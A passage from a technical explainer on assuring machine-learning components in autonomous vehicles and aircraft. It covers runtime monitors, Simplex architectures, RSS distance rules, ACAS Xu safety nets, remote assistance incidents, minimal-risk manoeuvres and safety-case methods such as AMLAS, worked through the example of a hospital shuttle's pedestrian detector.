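| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The monitor had not changed, but the network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor used to prevent, and more of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not stop. A developer who assumed that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, averaged over the four traffic levels, but the actual figure was 0.174.

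The same thing could happen to the shuttle. Suppose retraining reduces the low-sun misses from 250 to 100 a year, but the share the monitor catches falls from 90% to 60%.

| | Misses | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| After retraining | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The detector is better, but dangerous misses increase by 60% when the sun is low. The monitor would have to catch at least 75% of the remaining misses for the shuttle to be at least as safe as before.

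A drop in the share of misses that the monitor catches does not by itself make the shuttle less safe. If retraining had removed 150 of the misses that the monitor used to catch and changed nothing else, the 25 uncaught misses would have remained and the share would have fallen to 75%. An increase to 40 uncaught misses means that retraining also introduced at least 15 in encounters that used to be safe. Some may be negative flips, cases that the old detector handled correctly. Others may be pedestrians whom both versions miss, but whom the monitor caught only because of how the old detector behaved.

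Terrosi and colleagues present their experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car was immature and crashed every few kilometres, and they followed only one course of training. With the monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first in all four traffic conditions. The experiment also left out crashes that false alarms might cause. In heavy traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.8% of the simulation steps with the fifth version. At ten steps a second, this is one every 12.5 seconds on average, although a single event could produce several in a row. On a real road, braking that often would endanger the vehicles behind.

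Developers therefore cannot assume that a monitor's detection rate will stay the same when the model changes. Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the model and the monitor together after every such change. For the shuttle, the developer would have to run the monitor on the retrained detector's misses, since catching 225 of the old detector's misses is little evidence that the monitor will catch the 100 that remain.

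## What should the vehicle do when its learned component cannot be trusted?

A monitor that flags 225 of the shuttle's low-sun misses protects people only if the shuttle then responds sensibly. Containment means limiting the harm a wrong output can do, without correcting the model that produced it. The shuttle might brake, keep a larger distance, rely on another sensor or ask a person for help. Some forms of containment don't need a monitor, because they apply the same limit to every output, right or wrong.

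### Switching to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance is the general name for mechanisms that override an unverified controller when its commands would become dangerous. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes it, Simplex has a complex controller, a safety controller and a decision module. The complex controller drives well but is too complicated to verify, as learned controllers usually are. The safety controller does something much simpler, such as braking in a straight line, and engineers have proved that it works under stated conditions. The decision module chooses between them many times a second:

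1. It reads the vehicle's speed and its distance from obstacles.
2. It receives the complex controller's next command.
3. It calculates where the vehicle would be after following that command until the next check.
4. If the safety controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the command goes through. If not, the safety controller takes over.

The fourth step looks ahead because a vehicle can still be obeying a safety rule when it is too late to avoid breaking it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but no brakes can stop it in time. In their terms, the constraint set is all the states that currently satisfy the rule, and the safe set is the smaller group of states from which the controller can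 keep satisfying it.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 50 km/h, the decision module checks ten times a second, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car at 6 m/s². If the module lets one more command through, the car travels for 0.4 seconds before it slows down. The module therefore has to switch while the distance to the wall is still at least

0.4v + v²/(2 × 6) = 5.6 + 16.1 ≈ 22 metres

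If it waits until the wall is 10 metres away, the safety controller works as designed but the car still hits the wall at about 40 km/h.

The US Air Force has used the same idea on a real aircraft, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He did not respond to the cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

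Engineers can change the complex controller without repeating the proof, which makes Simplex attractive for models that developers retrain often. The proof covers every command that the complex controller could give. By contrast, the lidar monitor tested by Terrosi and colleagues caught only some dangerous situations. The share it caught depended on which ones the network got into, and the monitor became less effective as the network improved. A Simplex proof still depends on its assumptions, though, and a retrained controller may break them more often. For example, if the road is slippery and the car slows at only 3 m/s², the safe distance grows from 22 metres to 38, and a module that still uses 22 metres switches too late.

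A cautious decision module may instead switch to the backup so often that the complex controller hardly drives. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by providing several safety controllers and calculating during operation which states each can recover from. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that checks the backup controller's commands during operation instead of verifying the controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

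The quality of the learned controller still matters. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as a complement to testing and verification. A more basic difficulty for the shuttle is that Simplex protects against bad commands, not bad measurements. If the detector wrongly reports an empty road, the decision module calculates that there is plenty of room and lets the shuttle drive on.

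### A minimum following distance

Developers can also put limits on the planned motion. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such limits from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns five common-sense rules into formulas that apply to any planner, learned or not. The rules include "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Be careful of areas with limited visibility".

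For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

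With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², and the rear car at 50 km/h, the formula gives these distances:

| Front car | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Drives at 50 km/h | 23 m |
| Drives at 50 km/h and, by assumption, never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 19 m |
| Drives at 32 km/h | 30 m |
| Stands still | 35 m |

When the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must make a "proper response" by braking at b or more after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the response either restores a safe distance or stops the car before a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) examines the model with formal verification and states safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving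 towards each other.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Developers could guard against this by choosing a very large B, but the last term would vanish and the car would have to keep 35 metres from every vehicle, as if each one stood still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally at that distance, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

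The formula also relies on correct values for the front car's speed and position. If the tracking software reports 50 km/h when the front car is driving at 32, the rear car keeps 23 metres when it needs 30. If the detector misses the front car, the rule requires no distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object.

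### A second sensor with its own brakes

Mobileye's target was one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that validating the sensing to this standard would take only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. So little data is enough only if the sensing subsystems fail independently. Two subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 31,600 would then fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers can feasibly collect enough data to measure each subsystem's failure rate, but measuring how often the subsystems fail together would again require billions of hours.

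Two sensors together can miss many more pedestrians if they tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose the shuttle also has a radar that misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and it brakes if either the camera or the radar detects someone. The camera misses 250 pedestrians a year in low sun. If the radar's misses are independent of the camera's, the radar misses 2.5 of these 250. But suppose 20 of the 250 step out from between parked cars, where the radar also detects them too late. The radar then misses those 20 and about 1% of the other 230. That makes 22.3 pedestrians missed by both sensors, about nine times as many, even though the radar's overall miss rate can be the same in both cases.

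Some safeguards are almost entirely dependent on the component they are meant to back up. Running the same detector on two computers protects against a broken chip, but both copies miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components generally and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. But heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at once, and two networks trained on the same labelled recordings may learn the same labelling mistakes. Two sensors can also feed one tracking program that discards any object they don't both report, so a miss by either sensor is enough to lose the object.

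An independent emergency braking system avoids the last problem because it has its own sensor, software and access to the brakes. The lidar monitor that Terrosi and colleagues simulated was of this kind.

The vehicle will brake unnecessarily more often, because either channel can now stop it. If the shuttle braked only when camera and radar agreed, it would make fewer false stops but miss everyone whom either sensor missed, roughly 730 to 750 people a year in low sun instead of 250. False stops can also be dangerous. NHTSA records that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed a recall in March 2025 because its software sometimes wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard, which made a rear-end crash more likely.

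### Using reference tables where a network is wrong

In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers can find out in advance where a neural network is wrong and avoid using it there. Once a second, the system looks up the positions and speeds of two aircraft in a set of tables and gives one of five results: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. Neural networks can approximate the tables in far less space, but they do not reproduce them exactly.

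Ordinary testing can't rule out a dangerous difference. *Reluplex* (2017) notes that even 1.5 million simulated encounters do not prove that a network has no faults between the tested points. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) concluded that the compressed networks were unsafe after analysing them together with the aircraft's motion, since each advisory changes the situation in which the next one applies.

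Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore combined the networks with extracts from the tables. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft, which left three inputs: the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the other aircraft, and its relative heading. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide all possible inputs into boxes whose edges are the values listed in the table. This gave 304,000 boxes.
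2. Find the advisories that the table allows in each box. If its corners give "weak left" and "strong left", either is acceptable inside.
3. Calculate every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the box.
4. Accept the network for that box if all its possible advisories are among the table's. If it could also give "strong right", the box fails.
5. Store the table entries for the failed boxes on the aircraft. These form the "safety net".
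6. In flight, check which box the aircraft is in. Use the stored entries if the box is in the safety net, and the network if it isn't.

Step 3 covers infinitely many points, so it needs formal verification. A fast tool first calculates an outer limit on the network's possible outputs for each box. If that limit stays within the allowed advisories, the box passes. Otherwise, it remains undecided. The fast tool took about 15 minutes, and slower solvers then spent two to three days on the undecided boxes. The safety net took up less than a megabyte.

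High average agreement with the tables would have been a poor reason to trust the networks alone. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best networks agreed with the tables in more than 95% of cases. But beyond 10,000 feet, about 95% of the tables' advisories are "clear of conflict" anyway. Damour and colleagues found that agreement fell at short range, where a wrong turn matters most.

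Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, have since built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. They ran the networks at every point of the table's grid, rather than analysing whole boxes, and stored each wrong output.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share that the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
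| Size of networks and safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Size of a plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point by construction, even with a bad network, which would need a larger safety net. Between grid points, it uses the answer for the nearest one, so the guarantee is weaker than the one Damour and colleagues obtained for whole boxes. Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes they report with the 4 gibibytes that the full ACAS X tables need. The last row of the table, which is simple arithmetic, is a fairer comparison and shows that a plain table of advisories would be smaller than either safety net at this scale. Christensen and colleagues expect better storage to reduce the VCAS version to about 20 MiB. Networks might save more on the full system, which has about a billion states in each part, but no safety net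 of that size exists yet.

The method needs an input space small enough to search completely. Letting both speeds vary would have given Damour and colleagues 36.8 million boxes instead of 304,000. For camera images, a complete search is infeasible, as it is with direct model repair. The method also needs a reference that people trust. The ACAS Xu tables are part of an aviation standard, so matching them counts as being correct, and any bad advice in them would carry over. No table lists the right answer for every street photograph, so a pedestrian detector cannot have this kind of safety net. A learned component with a few numerical inputs, such as one that chooses a following distance, perhaps could.

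### Handing over to a driver

At Level 3 of automation, the vehicle can prompt the person at the wheel to take over. The person first has to notice the prompt, look at the road and understand what is happening. If that takes 8 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 222 metres while still relying on the component that cannot be trusted. Handover therefore suits problems that the vehicle can predict, such as the end of a mapped motorway, but not sudden ones, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

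A driver can also fail for the same reason as the component. Low sun, for example, can both blind a camera and dazzle the driver. Warnings alone would not have saved the F-16 pilot, so a vehicle also needs something it can do when nobody responds.

### Asking a remote worker

A Level 4 vehicle may have nobody on board, so operators add remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice but does not drive it. Remote assistance usually helps a vehicle that has already stopped, because the exchange takes too long for an emergency at speed.

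The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which remote assistance gave a car wrong advice. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

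The car had already stopped correctly before it asked, and it could have waited safely and legally until the bus left. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained the agent's answer, but the design problem is fairly clear, because one mistaken answer was enough to cancel a correct stop. If a fleet asks about 900 school buses with active signals each year, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 1% of those cases, the cars will pass nine buses illegally. A mistaken "Yes" only causes a delay. An operator could therefore accept "Yes" from one agent and require a second agent to confirm "No", although two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

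Remote guidance helped a Zoox robotaxi only after it had driven into a fire scene. On 20 June 2026, the empty vehicle met heavy smoke that hid the scene, where emergency crews had not yet put out cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a "teleguidance tactician". Barmann (2026) added a correction to *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* after Zoox explained that teleguidance is not remote control.

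Remote assistance cannot make up for a problem that the vehicle doesn't recognise. Zoox said that its software might fail to detect heavy smoke, so nothing prompted the vehicle to request help before it drove into the smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles. A week earlier, the head of US vehicle safety had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

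Human help can also be delayed when many vehicles ask for it at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025. A substation fire left about a third of the city without power, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this first. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the answers, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on.

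A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. A fleet has 800 cars, each needs an answer once per hour of driving, and an answer takes an agent 30 seconds. About seven of the team's 20 agents are busy at any time. Then the traffic lights go out, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The 20 agents can give 40 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 20 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 15, which means that 600 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

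Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More agents would help, but this example would need about 80, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests cars send may be more practical. Waymo said it set up its confirmation process during early deployment, when a car that sent too many requests was a much smaller problem.

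### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to its minimal risk condition, which for most road vehicles is a standstill. The best manoeuvre depends partly on what the vehicle can still perceive.

| Manoeuvre | What it requires | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | Working brakes | Another vehicle is close behind |
| Slow down gently and stop in the lane | Enough clear road ahead | The lane leads through a junction, a tunnel or a railway crossing |
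| Pull over to the kerb | Reliable detection of cyclists, parked cars and free space | The detector needed to find the space is the one that has failed |
| Drive slowly to a better place | A sensor that still works well enough at low speed | The remaining sensor has the same weakness |

Gentle braking makes a rear-end collision less likely. Suppose a robotaxi and the car following it are both travelling at 50 km/h, and the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of about 25 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², 7 metres are enough. But the robotaxi then needs 32 metres to stop instead of 12, so it could not stop in time for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. The vehicle should therefore brake hard when a collision is likely, but not for a general loss of confidence in a sensor.

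A stationary vehicle can also endanger people far from it. During the San Francisco power cut, the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that he sent five such messages in three hours. Waymo was still offering rides at 4 p.m. and paused the service at 6. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by *Fast Company*, gives figures from public records. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, people had to move about 60 of them by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with the mayor's messages.

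Each of those cars was standing still with its hazard lights on, which looks acceptable for a single car. A hazard analysis that considers one vehicle at a time would probably miss the danger, because it arises when dozens stop in the same district while emergency crews are busy. The hospital shuttle could cause danger on its own by stopping in front of the ambulance entrance. Its developer could mark such places on the map as no-stopping zones and have the shuttle drive slowly past them before it parks, if another sensor can confirm that the path is clear.

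The vehicle also has to leave its safe state eventually. Zoox found in 2025 that a stopped vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its teleguidance team, who would then look more closely. That system would not detect someone who had fallen next to a parked robotaxi without being hit.

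## How does a safety case argue that a mitigation is adequate?

Suppose the shuttle's developer combines two mitigations. It retrains the detector until it misses only 1 pedestrian in 2,000 in low sun, and it keeps the shuttle off the road at the times when 90% of the low-sun encounters would occur. The detector is then expected to miss 2.5 pedestrians a year in low sun and 9.5 in other conditions, which reduces the total from 259.5 to 12. To decide whether the shuttle may return to its campus, the hospital needs reasons to believe that low sun really is the cause, that the new miss rate will hold on the road, and that 12 misses a year is low enough. A safety case sets out those reasons in a form that other people can check.

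### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the retrained detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 2,000 in low sun". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report. An inference is the reason the evidence, or smaller claims, support a larger claim. The context specifies what the claim's words refer to, including the software version, the routes and the height of the sun that counts as low. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving, for example that the test camera sits at the same height as the shuttle's.

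Many developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. They put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only while its context and assumptions hold.

A defeater, or reason for doubt, can apply to any part of this structure. Suppose a report states that the new detector found 9,995 of 10,000 pedestrians in low sun. A reader might doubt the evidence, because annotators may have overlooked people in the glare. The reader might accept the evidence but doubt the inference, because the team recorded every image in summer. A video of the detector missing several pedestrians in a row would cast doubt on the claim itself.

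### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for one ML component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues explain the method using the example of a stop-sign detector, which Hawkins also uses.

| Stage | What it contributes | For the shuttle's detector |
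|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements that the component must meet in this vehicle and environment | Report a pedestrian early enough for the shuttle to stop from 25 km/h |
| 2. Requirements | A translation into measurable performance and robustness | A maximum miss rate that applies at every glare angle |
| 3. Data | Evidence that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Enough correctly labelled low-sun images from a comparable camera |
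| 4. Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training method, with the developers' own tests | A log of the versions tried and why the team chose this one |
| 5. Verification | Tests on data that played no part in development | Low-sun recordings that a separate team collected |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that the model still meets its requirements inside the vehicle | Tests on the shuttle's own computer, and monitoring in service |

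The translation in stage 2 can easily lose part of a requirement. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues turn three requirements into the single score of 0.90 that Hawkins uses. The developer must then justify the claim that a detector with this score meets all three. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

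Stage 3 also shows how quickly complete coverage becomes impractical. The example varies rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. Three or four levels of each give up to 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every viable one. Verification data don't have to be balanced or complete. For these, Paterson and colleagues recommend an "adversarial mindset", which means over-representing realistic cases likely to cause trouble.

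Stage 6 is necessary because the model the developers tested may differ from the one in the vehicle. In the example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely. The team therefore repeats its verification on that computer.

AMLAS takes the vehicle-level hazard analysis as given. If that analysis assigned the wrong requirement to the detector, the developer could complete all six stages and still have an unsafe shuttle. Teams have applied the method in healthcare, aerospace and driving, which suggests it is workable. It is harder to establish whether the method leads to safer products, which Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating.

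### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added trucks. The standard has required a claim-based safety case since its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), which also listed many topics that the developer has to consider or give a reason for omitting. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for safety. It also calls for indicators that would show, in service, if a claim had become false, and for an independent assessment of the case.

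ISO/PAS 8800 is narrower than UL 4600. The 2024 edition calls for an argument that the AI system meets the safety requirements the vehicle's developers assigned to it, and its causal model, dataset lifecycle and field activities supply much of the evidence. For the shuttle, it would help support the claim that the new detector performs well enough in low sun. UL 4600 would also cover passengers, maintenance and remote staff. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) likewise considers the older ISO standards insufficient for automation Levels 3 to 5 and treats UL 4600 as a complement to them.

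In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). These levels differ from those for cars. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2), but not aircraft that fly themselves. It lists objectives, and applicants must show how they meet each one. The objectives include defining the conditions in which the ML component will operate, showing that the data cover those conditions, and providing evidence that the model will perform as well on new inputs. EASA also requires applicants to verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

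### The argument for the shuttle

The developer's main claim could be: "With detector version 2 and the low-sun restriction, the risk to pedestrians on the campus routes from missed detections is acceptably low." It has agreed two limits with the hospital. The shuttle may have at most 15 dangerous misses a year in total, and it may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in any condition that the developer has identified. Six smaller claims support the main one:

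1. The developer understands the cause of the misses.
2. The mitigation addresses that cause.
3. It works across the whole triggering condition.
4. It causes no unacceptable new risk.
5. The residual risk meets both limits.
6. The operator will notice if the mitigation fails in service.

**Cause.** The missed pedestrians are visible in the recorded raw images, and the old detector misses them again when engineers replay the images. The training data contained few comparable scenes. However, a reviewer notices that most of the failures happened on one road after rain, so reflections from the asphalt could be the real trigger. The team therefore tests the old detector with low sun on a dry road and with high sun on a wet one. If it fails only in the first test, low sun is the better explanation. If it fails in both, the restriction covers too little and the argument fails at this step.

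The retrained detector finds pedestrians in held-out low-sun images, and does so more reliably than a version retrained on the same number of random images. But the team filmed all the new scenes with three colleagues in the same jackets, so the detector may have learned to recognise the jackets. Checking this requires images of other people in other places.

**Coverage.** The team reports the miss rate separately for several heights and directions of the sun, and for different distances and clothing. It added most of the glare to the images artificially, so the results may not hold for real glare, which also scatters inside the lens. Trials with dummies on a closed track can show whether artificial and real glare cause the same misses. The restriction to fixed hours also needs checking, because the December sun is low even at noon. The developer replaces it with a limit based on the sun's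 calculated height and its direction relative to the route.

Evidence about new risks from the mitigation includes a regression test in ordinary conditions, tests on scenes without pedestrians to reveal unnecessary braking, and a new hazard analysis of what happens if the restriction starts while a shuttle is on its route. However, a regression test of 10,000 ordinary encounters would probably not reveal even a fivefold increase in the miss rate. The developer can run the old and new versions on every recording from past service and have people review each disagreement. It can also limit the shuttle's mileage at first. These measures make a serious regression less likely to go unnoticed, but they do not prove that the miss rate is unchanged.

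**Residual risk.** The estimate of 12 misses meets the limit of 15, and a rate of 1 in 2,000 meets the limit for low sun, but both results are less certain than they look. With 2.5 misses in low sun, the total stays within 15 only if the other 950,000 encounters add at most 12.5. The new detector may therefore miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 76,000 in those encounters, and demonstrating such a low rate takes a great deal of testing.

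The estimate also assumes that the 5,000 remaining low-sun encounters are as easy for the detector as the 45,000 that the restriction removes. Without the restriction, the retrained detector would miss 25 pedestrians in all 50,000 encounters. If all 25 misses were in the remaining 5,000, the restriction would prevent none of them. The total would be 34.5 misses instead of 12, and the miss rate in the remaining encounters would be 1 in 200. The team therefore has to measure the miss rate on recordings from the times when the shuttle will still run.

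**Detection of failure.** The operator plans to review recordings and to withdraw the shuttle if misses exceed a set number. But if nobody is hurt, the detector's log won't show that it missed a pedestrian. Reviewing a random 1% of encounters would reveal one of the 12 expected misses about every eight years. The operator can find misses more efficiently by reviewing recordings in which the radar registered a moving object but the detector reported nobody. This search would not find pedestrians whom both sensors missed, so reports from staff and the public remain part of the evidence.

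The main claim covers only missed pedestrians on the campus routes, so even if all six claims are true, they do not show that the shuttle stops for ambulances.

### What to reopen after a change

A safety case describes one version of a vehicle. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every later update as well as the first release, but retraining a model also affects earlier stages. If the developer records which claims depend on each dataset, test and assumption, they can trace a change to the parts of the safety case it affects.

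| Change | Parts to reopen | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Data, test results in all conditions, tests of the monitor with the new model, ODD limits based on the old model, residual risk | The list of hazards, if the detector's function is the same |
| New monitor or threshold | Detection rate, false alarms and warning time, the hazards of extra stops, residual risk | The detector's own test results |
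| Wider ODD, such as a route past a school | Description of the environment, hazards, requirements, data, tests, number of encounters | Tests of the computer hardware |
| Narrower ODD | Number of encounters, how the shuttle leaves service, risks on detours | Test results for the remaining conditions, if the team reported them separately |

A monitor can need new tests even when the monitor itself hasn't changed, as Terrosi and colleagues' lidar experiment showed. Narrowing the ODD can invalidate an average, even though it looks like the safest change in the table. If a detector's 99% success rate came mostly from wide, quiet roads and the operator then closes those roads to the shuttle, the rate no longer applies to the roads the shuttle still uses.

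### SMIRK, a safety case open to inspection

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The researchers followed AMLAS, produced the 34 documents and datasets it prescribes, and released the software and images.

The safety case is long even though the ODD is limited to a single-lane country road, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The ODD excludes low sun, which was the shuttle's problem.

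When SMIRK's radar registers an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, an autoencoder compares the part of the image around the pedestrian with the training data, and SMIRK does not brake if that part looks too unfamiliar. This monitor can only cancel detections, so it can prevent braking for a traffic cone but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. Borg and colleagues considered unnecessary braking especially hard to control because the driver cannot counteract it, whereas a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses. That reasoning would not apply to a driverless shuttle, which has no driver to brake.

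Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images showing human figures that did not appear in the training data.

| Test | Detector alone | With the monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% | At least 93% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | At most 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | At most 7% |
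| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | At most 3% |

SMIRK cannot meet its requirements without the monitor because the detector alone produced too many false detections. Within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

SMIRK's reported figures give reason to doubt that its mitigation is adequate. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss in five images, which allows 1% to fail. The results use a limit of 3% instead. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences failed, which is within the 3% limit but does not meet the written requirement.

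The other problem is that 2,546 of the 2,762 misses the monitor added across all distances (92%) were images of a construction worker, the only adult man in this test set. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, but with the monitor SMIRK missed him in 2,600. Misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the worker because he looked unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues' log of erroneous behaviour includes weaknesses with distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not this one. The worker's miss rate of 3.8% is still below the 7% limit, so the overall results did not reveal the problem.

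Tests of the whole system did not reveal it either. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which used the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres in front of the car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle and, despite their paper's title, do not claim that it would be safe on a road. The simulator contains almost nothing beyond what the team put there, so the detector encountered very few objects that it could mistake for a person. All the simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature. The companies involved were so wary of liability that the published version largely conceals who contributed what.

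### Four ways to decide what is acceptable

SMIRK's limits apply to one component. Someone still has to decide how much risk from the whole vehicle is acceptable, and that decision can depend as much on the kind of criterion as on the evidence. Suppose human drivers on the shuttle's routes would dangerously overlook 20 pedestrians a year, including one in the remaining low-sun encounters.

| Criterion | What it asks | Result for the shuttle with 12 misses |
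|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk target | Is the risk below a set number? | Acceptable if the target is 15 |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Would any further reduction cost far more than it is worth? | Not yet acceptable if an affordable radar would prevent most of the misses |
| Better than human drivers | Is the risk lower than with people driving? | Better in total (12 against 20), worse in low sun (2.5 against 1) |
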